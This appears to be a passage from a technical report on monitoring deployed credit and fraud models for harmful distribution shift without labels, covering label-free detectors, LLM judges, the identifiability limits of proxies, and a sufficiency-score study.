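A successor called CALD, described in *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), monitors tabular foundation models. These networks are pretrained on millions of artificial datasets and can make predictions for a new table without further training. CALD briefly retrains the last part of such a network to contradict its own predictions on new cases while staying correct on a few labelled old ones. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these aims conflict, and the error on the old cases stays high. An unusually low error therefore triggers an alarm.

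On six of seven harmful shifts, the better of CALD's two versions raised an alarm at least 99% of the time. CALD did much worse on benign shifts. On credit-default data, one version raised a false alarm every time and the other 24% of the time. Both versions raised false alarms at least 98% of the time on bank-marketing data, and at least 92% of the time on data about diabetes patients' readmission to hospital, where the model's accuracy had actually improved. The study counts the credit shift as benign because accuracy fell by only 2.8 percentage points, but a lender might consider that drop harmful. It also excludes concept shift, pure label shift and engineering errors from the method's scope.

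### Predicting where the model will be wrong

Before D3M, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) tried to predict a model's errors directly in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They trained a second model, an error estimator, on old labelled cases to predict the size of the deployed model's error. A credit model might be reliable overall but weak on applicants with short credit histories, and the estimator only has to learn which groups the model predicts poorly.

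The estimator can be quite inaccurate, because the method uses it only to separate likely large errors from the rest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 old cases had large errors. The estimator flags 90 cases, of which 72 really had large errors and 18 did not, so it falsely flagged 1.8% of all cases. For new cases, the method uses this limit:

share of large errors now ≥ share flagged now − share falsely flagged in the old data

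If the estimator now flags 15% of cases, at least 13.2% should have large errors, compared with 10% before. The software raises an alarm when the increase exceeds a margin for chance plus a tolerance set by the owner. The margin accounts for repeated checking, so the lender can check the result daily and still control the false-alarm rate.

The guarantee assumes that the falsely flagged share does not rise, but it can rise even when the estimator works as well as before. If the flagged share doubles from 9% to 18% and a fifth of the flags are still wrong, the falsely flagged share also doubles, from 1.8% to 3.6%. In realistic tests, Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption.

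The main experiments used a more sensitive version, which compares the 13.2% with the 7.2% of old cases that the estimator flagged correctly. Adding the 1.8% back to both figures shows that this only tests whether the estimator flags more than the 9% of cases it used to flag. The test therefore detects drift toward the kinds of cases where the model used to fail. If the same kinds of people apply but more of them default, the flagged share stays the same and the test misses the change.

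On artificial shifts in four datasets, including one on home-equity credit, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A harder test took models that predicted incomes in one US state in 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. In this test, an alarm was strong evidence of harm, since only 2% of alarms were false. But the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm was weak evidence that no harmful shift had occurred.

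Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that the assumptions behind label-free methods are hard to check. Their method uses another model's guesses as labels for most cases, then corrects the result with a few true labels:

corrected error rate = error rate against the guesses + (true error rate − error rate against the guesses, both in the labelled sample)

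Suppose the deployed model contradicts the guesses in 6% of 1,000 new cases. In another 100 cases with true labels, it is wrong in 10% and contradicts the guesses in 7%. Adding this 3-point difference to the 6% gives a corrected error rate of 9%. Poor guesses make this estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of current ones. Early defaults do not meet this condition, but cases from a random audit would.

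In a test on images that became gradually noisier, each step added one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The model's error passed the limit at step 600. A method that combined true labels with guesses for the unlabelled cases raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for true labels alone. A label-free method never raised an alarm. Most of the useful evidence came from the true labels.

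### Overrides, manual reviews and complaints

Engineers can track how many borderline applications the lender's underwriters review manually, how often the underwriters override the model's recommendation, and how many complaints customers make about decisions.

Staff sometimes have information that the model doesn't. An underwriter who phones applicants may hear about rising rents long before anyone defaults. But Solozobov warns that such signals are noisy. If underwriters normally override 10% of 200 recommendations a month, chance alone will usually produce between about 12 and 28 overrides.

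The number of overrides also depends on the staff as well as on the model:

overrides = wrong recommendations × share that staff correct + right recommendations × share that staff reverse by mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation even when there is reason to doubt it. Suppose a model makes 20 wrong recommendations a month, and underwriters correct 60% of them, or 12. A year later it makes 40 a month, but the underwriters have grown used to trusting it and correct only 30%, which is again 12. The number of corrections is the same, but uncorrected errors have risen from 8 to 28 a month.

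Staffing can have a similar effect. If half the underwriters leave and the rest have less time for each file, they will probably question fewer recommendations, so the model will seem to have improved. A policy change can make the model seem worse. If the lender starts to review all applicants with scores from 0.04 to 0.08, instead of 0.05 to 0.07, the review rate will jump even though the model hasn't changed.

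The lender should therefore record staffing, time per file and policy changes next to these rates. It can also ask some underwriters to decide before they see the model's recommendation. The resulting disagreement rate does not depend on their willingness to contradict a computer, although they may still be wrong about who will repay. Neither figure covers applications the lender approves or rejects automatically.

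Complaints tend to reveal a model that is too strict sooner than one that is too lenient. A reliable applicant may complain about being refused a credit card, but someone who is about to default will not complain about getting one. In fraud detection, a customer is likely to call at once if the bank blocks a genuine payment, but nobody reports a missed fraud until they notice it. Complaints can also rise simply because the bank has made it easier to complain.

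### Estimating final outcomes from early ones

A cohort is a group of accounts opened, or payments made, in the same period. The lender knows from older cohorts how defaults usually build up with age, and it can use this maturation curve to project a younger cohort's final total:

estimated final defaults = defaults so far ÷ share usually recorded by this age

Suppose 20% of the defaults that occur within 18 months are usually on record after six months. Of the 1,000 cards opened in June 2026, 10 are in default at the end of December. The estimated 18-month total is 10 ÷ 0.20 = 50 defaults, or 5% of the cards. Counting only the cards with final labels, all of which are defaults, would give a misleading rate of 100%.

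The estimate is rough because, allowing for chance, 10 early defaults are compatible with a final total of anywhere from about 24 to 92. If 60% of defaults are usually on record after a year and the lender has seen 30 by then, the estimate is still 50, but the range narrows to about 34 to 71.

The lender can also compare early defaults with the model's predictions. If the scores of the 1,000 cardholders add up to 50 expected defaults, about 10 should appear in the first six months. Chance alone would produce 18 or more only about 1.4% of the time. Unlike a drift test, this comparison can reveal concept shift, because it uses what borrowers did.

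But the method assumes that the curve stays the same. Suppose a bank's fraud model blocks 300 frauds a month and misses 200. Cardholders usually report 60% of the missed frauds within two weeks. The bank then adds a one-tap reporting button to its app, and they report 90% in that time. The model and the fraudsters have not changed:

| | Usual reporting | Faster reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds missed | 200 | 200 |
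| Reported within two weeks | 120 | 180 |
| Estimated total missed, using the old curve | 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 | 180 ÷ 0.6 = 300 |
| Estimated recall | 300 ÷ 500 = 60% | 300 ÷ 600 = 50% |

Faster reporting alone has made the model look much worse. The bank can discover the mistake by waiting, because only 20 more reports arrive instead of the 120 the old curve predicts.

Slower reporting is more dangerous because it makes a model look better. If the lender lets struggling borrowers skip payments for three months, fewer of them will be 90 days overdue by month six. Dividing by the usual 20% will then give too low an estimate, and the committee may keep a failing model.

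Solozobov adds that the early cases may not represent the rest. Someone who never makes a payment may have lied on the application, while someone who defaults in month 15 may have lost a job. A model could get better at identifying the first kind of borrower and worse at identifying the second, and the early figures would show only the improvement.

### Substitute labels and language models as judges

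A substitute label stands in for the true outcome until that outcome is known. It can come from a rule, such as one that treats a payment as fraudulent if the same card made purchases in two distant cities within an hour. Solozobov warns that attackers will learn to avoid whatever such a rule looks for. A rule that uses only the model's own inputs also adds no new facts about the case.

Outside data can add such facts. A credit bureau may report that a borrower has stopped paying another lender, or a card network may warn that criminals have stolen card numbers from a shop. These reports are still imperfect labels, because a borrower may miss a payment elsewhere but keep paying this lender, and not every stolen card number leads to a fraudulent payment.

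Teams increasingly use one language model as a judge of the text another model writes, giving it instructions or a list of criteria. A judge can mark thousands of answers within hours. Researchers often measure how well judges agree with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

The results vary by task. *PRBench* (2025) had model judges and experts check answers to 101 professional tasks against detailed criteria. The best two judges had an average kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.59 between experts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 items, and 27 reached its top tier, where agreement with people was comparable to the 0.80 between human annotators.

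In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 machine-written appeal judgments. The model judge's agreement with them on the categorical prediction had a kappa of 0.45, and its rank correlations with their ratings ranged from 0.45 for factual consistency to 0.77 for consistency of the verdict. The paper calls this agreement robust, but a kappa of 0.45 is usually considered moderate, and 50 cases is a small sample. A bank should therefore test a model judge on the bank's own task, with the bank's own experts, before relying on it.

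Repeatability does not show that a judge's scores are accurate either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns an AI dental-hygiene coach, cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters. It also cites evidence that judges favour their own text, possibly because they score familiar text higher.

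A judge can also share the errors of the model it rates. Suppose a chatbot gives yes-or-no answers about a bank's fees, and it and the judge are each wrong in 10 of 100 cases. If their errors are independent, they will typically both be wrong in one case and agree in 82, so the chatbot appears 82% accurate when it is actually 90% accurate. If they are wrong in the same 10 cases, they always agree, and the chatbot appears perfect. Their errors can overlap when both learned from similar text or misread the same clause in the fee schedule.

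Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for equally correlated measurements gives:

effective number of judges = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

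A different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built for grading, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one grading model's confident errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' correction method takes a similar approach. In a test where a language model was given harder questions over time, their method raised an alarm at about step 450 with a strong judge and step 509 with a weak one, compared with about step 530 using true labels alone.

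These studies concern text that an expert can assess by reading it. A judge model could check whether a loan summary matches the application, but its verdict on whether the applicant will repay would only be a second prediction.

### Which signals carry news about outcomes

To sort these signals, the lender can ask whether each would change if people with the same files began to default more often:

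| Signal | Typical delay | Would it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models that nobody retrains, including D3M | Minutes to hours | No |
| Disagreement with a challenger retrained on recent outcomes | Weeks to months, plus the label delay | Yes |
| Learned error estimator | Minutes to hours | No |
| Reviews and overrides | Days to weeks | Only if staff learn facts that the model lacks |
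| Complaints | Days to weeks | Rarely in credit, but fraud reports are outcomes |
| Early defaults or reported frauds | Days to weeks for fraud, months for credit | Yes |
| Rules or judges that use only the application | Minutes to hours | No |
| Outside records of later events | Depends on the supplier | Yes, if the borrowers' problems appear in them |

Solozobov gives disagreement and substitute labels "moderate" coverage of concept shift, but calls the weights behind these ratings heuristic and did not test either signal. The ratings are too high for models and rules that use only the old inputs and were developed without data on recent outcomes.

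At the end of December 2026, the lender has almost no defaults among the roughly 4,000 cards it has opened since September, because hardly any of those borrowers could be 90 days overdue yet. Its only information about repayment on these cards comes from the first missed payments, the credit bureau's reports, and what underwriters have heard from applicants.

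## Why proxies alone cannot confirm that a model is still right

If the lender had no records of missed payments or credit-bureau reports, it would have to judge its model using only new applications and its existing models' outputs on them. With enough applications, it could measure drift, uncertainty and disagreement very precisely, but it still could not find out whether people with the same files had begun to default more often.

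### The argument

Call a model frozen if nobody has retrained it on newer outcomes. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A label-free statistic depends only on the new inputs, old data and frozen models.
2. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of the statistic.
3. P(Y given X) can change while P(X) stays the same.
4. So after such a change, the statistic is no likelier to raise an alarm than if the model were healthy.

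Concept shift with unchanged inputs is therefore a blind spot, as defined earlier, of every label-free indicator, including the PSI, average entropy, estimated accuracy and disagreement between frozen models. Solozobov gives the argument for statistics that are fixed functions of the inputs. The argument also applies to methods that use random numbers, such as D3M, because those numbers are unrelated to who repays.

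The second premise holds only if the whole batch of applications looks the same as before, not just each application on its own. Fifty nearly identical applications in one day could set off an alarm even if each were ordinary.

The third premise needs only an example. Let X be 1 for applicants who have recently missed a payment to another lender, and 0 for everyone else. The default rates are far higher than a card lender would accept, which makes the effect easier to see. The model gives scores of 0.8 and 0.1 to the two groups and predicts default when X is 1. Then missed payments stop being informative, and both groups default at the same rate:

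| Group | Share of applicants | Prediction | Default rate before | Default rate after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 30% | default | 80% | 31% | 80% | 31% |
| X = 0 | 70% | repay | 10% | 31% | 90% | 69% |
| All | 100% | | 31% | 31% | 87% | 57.6% |

Accuracy falls from 87% to 57.6%. Predicting that everyone will repay would now be more accurate, at 69%. But the accuracy estimated from average confidence is still 87%, because the applications and the scores have not changed. To detect the drop, the lender has to know which applicants defaulted. The total number of defaults is not enough, because the average score and the overall default rate are both still 31%.

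A few labels would help detect the model's drop in accuracy, but a million more applications without known outcomes would not. Among 20 randomly chosen applicants with known outcomes, the model would typically be right about 12 times instead of 17.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a version of this result for statistics that combine a model's predicted errors. The proof uses total variation distance, which also appears in the theory behind D3M:

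P(alarm after the change) − P(alarm before) ≤ distance between the old and new distributions of the inputs

If the inputs have not changed, the distance is zero and the alarm does no better than chance. Sanderink tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs. The combined error predictions separated distorted photographs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, which is chance. The method received identical inputs both times in that second test, so the result follows from the design and illustrates the theorem but adds little evidence for it.

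The same paper includes a less artificial test, on a model that ranks up to 100 AI-related US stocks by expected return. The combined error predictions identified the model's bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55. An index built from completed forecasts reached 0.72, and a monitor that used the returns so far on unfinished forecasts reached about 0.80. These partial returns are similar to a lender's early defaults. This was a historical simulation on one group of stocks, and better detection did not lead to better decisions in it, as a strategy that paused trading on the index's warnings earned less relative to its risk than one that never paused.

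### When unlabelled data determine accuracy

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one possible value for it. Garg and colleagues consider estimating a model's current accuracy from old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones. They show (Proposition 1) that, without assumptions about the classifier, this accuracy is identifiable if and only if the data and one's assumptions about the shift between the old and new cases leave only one possible P(Y given X) for the new cases.

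One half of the proof is simple, because anyone who knows P(X) and P(Y given X) can calculate any model's accuracy. For the other half, suppose that two different sets of default risks, A and B, both fit the data. A classifier that predicts default wherever the risk is higher in A than in B, and repayment wherever it is lower, is more accurate if A is true than if B is true, but the data cannot show which is true. The lender's model is such a classifier. If A is the set of risks before the change and B the set after it, the gap in accuracy is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.21, or 29.4 percentage points.

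The result is about classifiers in general, and a particular classifier's accuracy can stay the same when risk changes. If the default rates had changed from 80% and 10% to 73% and 7%, the lender's model would still be right 87% of the time.

It follows (Corollary 1) that without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Suppose the share of applicants who recently missed a payment elsewhere rises from 30% to 70%. The lender can see the rise but not which kind of shift caused it. Under covariate shift, the default rate stays the same among applicants with a missed payment and among those without one. Under label shift, the share with a missed payment stays at 77% among defaulters and 9% among good payers, so about 89% of the new applicants would have to be defaulters to bring the overall share to 70%.

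| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate when X = 1 | 80% | 99% |
| Default rate when X = 0 | 10% | 67% |
| Overall default rate | 59% | 89% |
| Accuracy of the model | 83% | 79% |
| Missed defaults, as a share of all applicants | 3% | 20% |

The unlabelled data fit both columns equally well. Accuracy differs by only four points between them, but missed defaults are nearly seven times as common under label shift. A committee that looked only at accuracy might conclude that the choice of assumption hardly matters.

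Without either assumption, the default rate in each group could be anything from 0% to 100%, and so could the model's accuracy.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with two bell curves, but a sign error in their derivation leads them to claim slightly too much, that covariate shift and label shift give different error rates for every classifier. In the lender's example, a model that marks nobody has an error rate of 59% under covariate shift and 89% under label shift, while a model that marks everybody has error rates of 41% and 11%. The higher error rate switches from label shift to covariate shift, so with bell curves the two rates must be equal at some cut-off in between. The corollary still holds, because a general method would have to work at the other cut-offs too.

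### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Accuracy is identifiable under either covariate shift or label shift if a further condition holds. Covariate shift requires that every kind of new applicant also occur in the old data, and label shift requires that defaulters' files differ from those of good payers. If 30% of both groups had missed a payment elsewhere, for example, the share of applicants with missed payments would not help estimate how many will default.

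Real changes often fit neither assumption, so researchers have proposed broader ones. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes sparse joint shift, which lets the outcomes and a few features change together. Among cases with the same outcome and the same values of those features, the other features must be distributed as before. In the paper's example, customers become more likely to leave a company in some US states and less likely in others. Similarly, a lender might see defaults rise in Texas and fall in Ohio. Texas would then have more applicants whose files resemble those of past Texan defaulters, and an estimator could use this increase to calculate the new default rate.

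This requires the remaining features to distinguish defaulters from good payers well enough, and it fails if more than half of the features may shift. On real datasets with natural shifts, Chen and colleagues' method cut the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard methods.

Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, relax label shift in another way. They point out that patients with a given disease might have different symptoms after COVID-19 than before, which cannot happen under label shift. Their assumption allows a kind of file to become more or less common, as long as its frequency changes by the same factor among defaulters and good payers. Every applicant's odds of default then still change by one common factor. A rise in rents that hurts tenants but not homeowners would break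 the assumption if the application form records housing.

These assumptions do not enable the lender to detect the fall to 57.6% in the original example. When the inputs have not changed, the data always fit the explanation that nothing has changed. All four assumptions allow that explanation, so if one of them leaves only a single explanation, it must be that one. Chen and colleagues likewise note that when the inputs are identical, a change estimated from features alone is zero, while the real change can be arbitrarily large. An assumption that restores identifiability therefore rules out this kind of concept shift in advance, and someone has to justify ruling it out.

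At the lender, the people best placed to do so are mostly outside the monitoring team:

| Assumption | What must stay the same | Who could vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The default risk for each kind of file | Credit analysts who follow rents, jobs and interest rates |
| Label shift | The typical files of defaulters and of good payers | Collections staff who see who is falling behind |
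| Sparse joint shift | The other features, once outcome and the shifted features are fixed | Regional and product managers who know what changed and where |
| General conditional shift | The relative odds of default between any two kinds of file | Analysts who can show that a change affects all borrowers alike |

Their opinions can be wrong, but they use information that is not in the application data. The lender can also compare its past cohorts. If the default rate for each kind of file hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 cohorts, covariate shift is a reasonable assumption for ordinary years, though not for a year with an unusual shock.

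Unlabelled data can sometimes refute an assumption. Under label shift, the share of applicants with a recent missed payment must lie between 9%, the share among good payers, and 77%, the share among defaulters. A share of 80% would therefore rule out label shift. A share of 70% is compatible with label shift but does not confirm it, as the comparison with covariate shift showed.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, advise anyone deploying a model to first state how they assume the new data relate to the old, then collect new labels if that assumption does not settle the question. They study models that return a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. For example, a hospital tool might list possible diagnoses and be required to include sepsis for 90% of the patients who have it. Sepsis might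 now occur only in patients who resemble earlier cases, or also in a group that looks quite different. If the unlabelled records are the same in both situations, the tool's lists will be the same. To meet the 90% requirement in both situations, it must list sepsis for many patients in the unfamiliar group, and if none of them has it, those warnings are unnecessary.

Han and colleagues prove that this drawback is unavoidable without labels or an assumption about the shift, though they add that their result does not rule out label-free guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or similar restrictions. In their experiments, they used one video dataset to set a separate threshold for each human action, so that the prediction set should contain the correct action 90% of the time. It did so 93% of the time with new camera views from the same dataset, but 49% of the time on a different dataset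 recorded with other sensors, where the figure for the worst action was close to zero. The old labels alone could not have shown in advance which result would occur.

### Concept shift that also changes the inputs

An engineer could reply that the argument concerns an unusual case. A rise in rents, for example, would probably also change who applies for cards and how much they already owe, so feature monitoring could detect it indirectly.

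Solozobov cites a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues in which fully unsupervised detectors could detect concept shift, a change in P(Y given X), only when the inputs changed as well. An input alarm can therefore be evidence of concept shift to the extent that input changes and concept shift occur together.

Suppose 60% of harmful concept shifts also change the inputs enough for an indicator to raise an alarm 80% of the time. For the other 40%, the indicator raises an alarm only at its false-alarm rate of 20%. Overall, an alarm follows 56% of harmful shifts. If the chance of a harmful shift was 5% beforehand, a month without an alarm lowers it to about 2.8%, compared with 1.3% if every shift changed the inputs this much. As in the earlier example, further months without an alarm cannot rule out the shifts that don't affect the indicator, so the chance never falls below about 2.1%.

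The 60% figure is the weak point because the lender could estimate it only from past concept shifts confirmed with labels, and few lenders will have seen many of these. A new kind of shock could also affect the inputs differently from earlier shocks.

### Margin density

Some researchers have claimed to track P(Y given X) without labels. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) describes a method that monitors margin density, the share of cases in the region where a classifier is uncertain. For some classifiers, this region is a band around the boundary between the two predictions. For a group of models trained on different features, it is where the models disagree. Sethi and Kantardzic say the method follows changes in P(Y given X) "vicariously", and they treat a change in margin density as a reason to check further.

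They tested it on six datasets into which they had introduced drift and four from cybersecurity. It raised far fewer false alarms than methods that monitor only the features, and performed about as well as a detector with all the labels. This is good evidence that cases near the boundary matter more than cases elsewhere, but it does not show that the method can detect concept shift when inputs stay the same, because margin density depends only on the inputs and a frozen model. In the lender's example, all scores are 0.8 or 0.1, so an uncertain region from 0.4 to 0.6 would be empty both before and after accuracy falls to 57.6%.

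Sethi and Kantardzic also argue that labels are too expensive to use for detection. They calculate that checking a model that flags hate speech by labelling 0.5% of Twitter's 500 million daily posts would cost $50,000 a day. But the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many posts people label, not on the percentage. At the same price per post, labelling 1,000 randomly chosen posts would cost $20 and would measure an error rate of 10% to within about two percentage points. Margin density is more useful where each label is expensive or slow to obtain, as in lending. It can then help people decide when to look for labels.

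### Frozen and retrained pairs of models

Mahdi, Pardede and colleagues (2020) present a more serious challenge in *Fast Reaction to Sudden Concept Drift in the Absence of Class Labels*. Their method compares the predictions of two classifiers and raises an alarm when they disagree more often. They tested it on artificial data streams in which the numerical inputs stay evenly spread between 0 and 1, while the rule that assigns the labels reverses every 20,000 cases. This is concept shift with unchanged inputs, yet the method detected all four reversals on each of three streams, after an average of 24 to 36 cases.

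If both classifiers had been frozen, their rate of disagreement could not have changed. *Diversity Measure for Drift Detection in Data Streams* (Mahdi, Bevinakoppa and Singh, 2025), a later account of the method, explains that the comparison uses no labels, but half of the data are labelled and the software keeps training on newly labelled cases. Information about the reversal can therefore enter through training, and the two classifiers disagree as they adapt to it in different ways. The result does not contradict the argument. It would also be hard to reproduce at a lender with 33 applications a day, because 36 cases arrive in little more than a day but their labels take up to 18 months.

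The same distinction applies to challenger models. Suppose the lender has a challenger that, like the deployed model, predicts default when X is 1. If the lender retrains neither model, they agree on every applicant before and after the change. If the lender instead trains the challenger on outcomes from after the change, the challenger learns that 31% of each group defaults and predicts that everyone will repay. The two models then disagree about every applicant with a recent missed payment, and the disagreement rate rises from 0% to 30%.

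Sethi and Kantardzic describe an older method, Paired Learners, that also works this way. It compares the accuracy of a model trained on all past data with that of a model trained only on recent data. The argument does not apply to such comparisons because the newer model was trained on recent outcomes.

They also provide evidence no sooner than those outcomes do. In December 2026, a challenger trained on the lender's complete labels would have no training data from cards opened after June 2025.

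### A test that misses harmless changes

Solozobov supports the argument with a mathematical note, *Conformal Blindness* by Johan Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), describing it as a case where the inputs stay the same and P(Y given X) changes. The note proves something close to the opposite. It studies conformal test martingales, which use true labels to test whether new data still behave like old data. For each case, the software calculates how typical the outcome is for those features, compared with earlier cases. It then places imaginary bets that these values will stop being evenly spread. If the winnings grow very large, the data have probably changed.

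Szabadváry takes two variables, X and Y, with a bell-shaped joint distribution and a correlation of 0.5. The test uses the true P(Y given X), the best possible choice for prediction, to measure how typical a case is. Moving the averages of X and Y from (0, 0) to (2, 2) made the winnings exceed 10²⁵⁵. Moving them to (20, 10), ten times as far in X, produced no signal, although the old and new data no longer overlapped.

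The move to (20, 10) is a huge change in the inputs that the test does not detect, but it is harmless, unlike the change in outcomes that the lender's label-free indicators miss. It leaves P(Y given X) unchanged, so predictions for the new cases are as reliable as before and the ranges around them are no wider.

Tests of this kind can miss harmful changes too. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports simulations in which a change in the share of each label reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Only a small fraction of the martingales detected the change, even when it came after a period of normal data. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) describes martingales designed for concept shift, which compare cases with the same label. Labels are therefore necessary but not always sufficient, and a lender that wants to know whether its model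 is making more mistakes should use its labels to count them.

### Fraudsters who imitate ordinary customers

Fraudsters have a reason to look for forms of concept shift that a bank's monitoring will miss, whereas rents don't rise in order to evade monitoring. If fraudsters learn to make their payments resemble ordinary ones, the risk of fraud among ordinary-looking payments rises while the model's inputs hardly change.

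Fraud is also rare, which limits how much the inputs can change. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a month, of which 100 are fraudulent. The model marks the 2,000 payments that look unusual, and 80 of the frauds are among them. Then 40 of those 80 begin to look ordinary:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that look unusual | 2,000 | 1,960 |
| Frauds among them | 80 | 40 |
| Frauds that look ordinary | 20 | 60 |
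| Recall | 80% | 40% |

Recall has halved, but a 2% drop in unusual payments is within the range that chance alone would usually produce, about 1,913 to 2,087. A bank with far more payments could detect the drop, but might read it as good news. If fraud stays at 0.1% of payments and legitimate customers behave as before, a change in fraudsters' tactics cannot alter the share of any type of payment by more than 0.1 percentage points.

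Making the detector more sensitive creates another weakness. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that an adversary can exploit an overly reactive detector to manipulate what the model learns or to make its owner spend too much on labels. Szabadváry suggests that someone who knows both the test and the old data might be able to design a change that the test cannot detect, but leaves open when this is possible.

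The bank in the example could still learn of the 40 additional missed frauds from cardholders' reports, because these depend on whether a payment was fraudulent rather than on how it looked.

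## Two tests on fraud and credit data

A bank that tracks drift, uncertainty and disagreement must decide what to report to its risk committee. It could combine these indicators into a single number for how far the committee can rely on its evidence. Solozobov proposed such a number in April 2026 and tested it on online payments. A companion study from the same month applied the same monitoring software to consumer loans.

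The Governance Drift Toolkit is an open-source package that monitors seven kinds of proxy indicator, according to its project page, *Label-free monitoring of governance evidence degradation in risk decision systems*. It also recommends responses, from an alert to restoring an earlier version of the model. The two tests covered only three of the seven kinds: changes in the scores, changes in the features, and uncertainty.

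### The sufficiency score

The number is called the sufficiency score, S. It runs from 0 to 1 and grades the evidence about a model rather than the model itself. In the fraud test, the formula was:

S = A × (0.20 × completeness + 0.30 × freshness + 0.30 × reliability + 0.20 × representativeness)

- Completeness is the share of decisions in the current period that have confirmed labels.
- Freshness falls as the newest labels age. At the rate Solozobov chose, it halves about every 35 days.
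- Reliability is the model's performance, measured by its F1 score once labels exist.
- Representativeness is how closely current cases resemble those in the reference window.

The multiplier A is a gate. Without it, fresh labels and familiar inputs could make up for a model that hardly works. It depends on completeness and reliability:

A = min(1, completeness ÷ 0.6) × min(1, reliability ÷ reliability threshold)

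If completeness and reliability are both above their thresholds, A is 1 and the score doesn't change. If completeness meets its threshold but reliability is a tenth of its own, A reduces the score by nine-tenths. A score of at least 0.8 counts as sufficient, one from 0.5 up to 0.8 as degraded, and anything lower as insufficient.

Solozobov calculated two versions of the score. The actual score uses the true labels, which a bank would not have until later. The proxy score takes completeness and freshness from the bank's records and estimates reliability and representativeness from indicators. Solozobov first converted each indicator to a health reading, which is 1 when nothing has changed and 0 when the change reaches a set cap. With a cap of 0.5, for example, a score PSI of 0.115 gives a reading of 0.77. Proxy reliability is a weighted average of the readings for scores and uncertainty, and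 proxy representativeness is the average of the readings for scores and features.

Here are both versions for the last period of a scenario in which Solozobov changed only the labels:

| | Proxy version | Actual version |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Freshness | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Reliability | 0.641 | 0.008 |
| Representativeness | 0.771 | 0.629 |
| Weighted sum | 0.44 | 0.22 |
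| Gate A | 0.667 | 0.036 |
| Sufficiency score S | 0.294 | 0.008 |

In the proxy version, reliability is above its threshold of 0.55, so only the missing labels lower the gate, to 0.400 ÷ 0.6 = 0.667. In the actual version, the threshold is 0.15 because F1 is on a different scale, and the gate is 0.667 × (0.008 ÷ 0.15), or about 0.036. The actual score is close to zero because the model's F1 has collapsed, but the proxy column does not show this.

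### Online payments

The fraud test used IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of 590,540 online payments over 182 days, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days and monitored it over five further 30-day windows. One run left the data unchanged. The others added random noise to three features, added noise and flipped some labels, or relabelled a growing share of frauds as genuine without changing the features.

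The study counts a change as detected if the proxy score is more than 0.05 below its value in the undisturbed run. The same margin can be applied to the actual scores, which gives the third column of this table:

| Change to the data | Windows where the proxy score fell by over 0.05 | Windows where the actual score fell by over 0.05 | Proxy score, last window | Actual score, last window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
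| None | | | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Noise in the inputs | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Noise and flipped labels | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Labels only | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

Solozobov reports the second column as detection rates of 100%, 100% and 0%. The result is much less favourable when measured against the actual score. The proxy score signalled in ten windows, but the actual score had fallen by the same margin in only three of them. The actual score had also fallen in three windows where the proxy score gave no signal.

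In the last window, the proxy score ranks the three disturbances in the wrong order. It is lowest for noise alone, which did the least damage, and highest for the label change, which did the most. A committee that used the score to choose one of three such models to investigate would choose the least damaged one.

Some of the detected changes were harmless. In the first window, F1 was 0.179 with noise and 0.178 without it, yet that window counts as a success in the study.

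The 0% result follows from the design, because relabelling gave the software the same numbers as the undisturbed run. It is a useful check on the software, because any difference would have meant that labels were leaking into the monitors. But it adds nothing to the impossibility argument, and it cannot show how often real fraudsters change their methods without changing the inputs.

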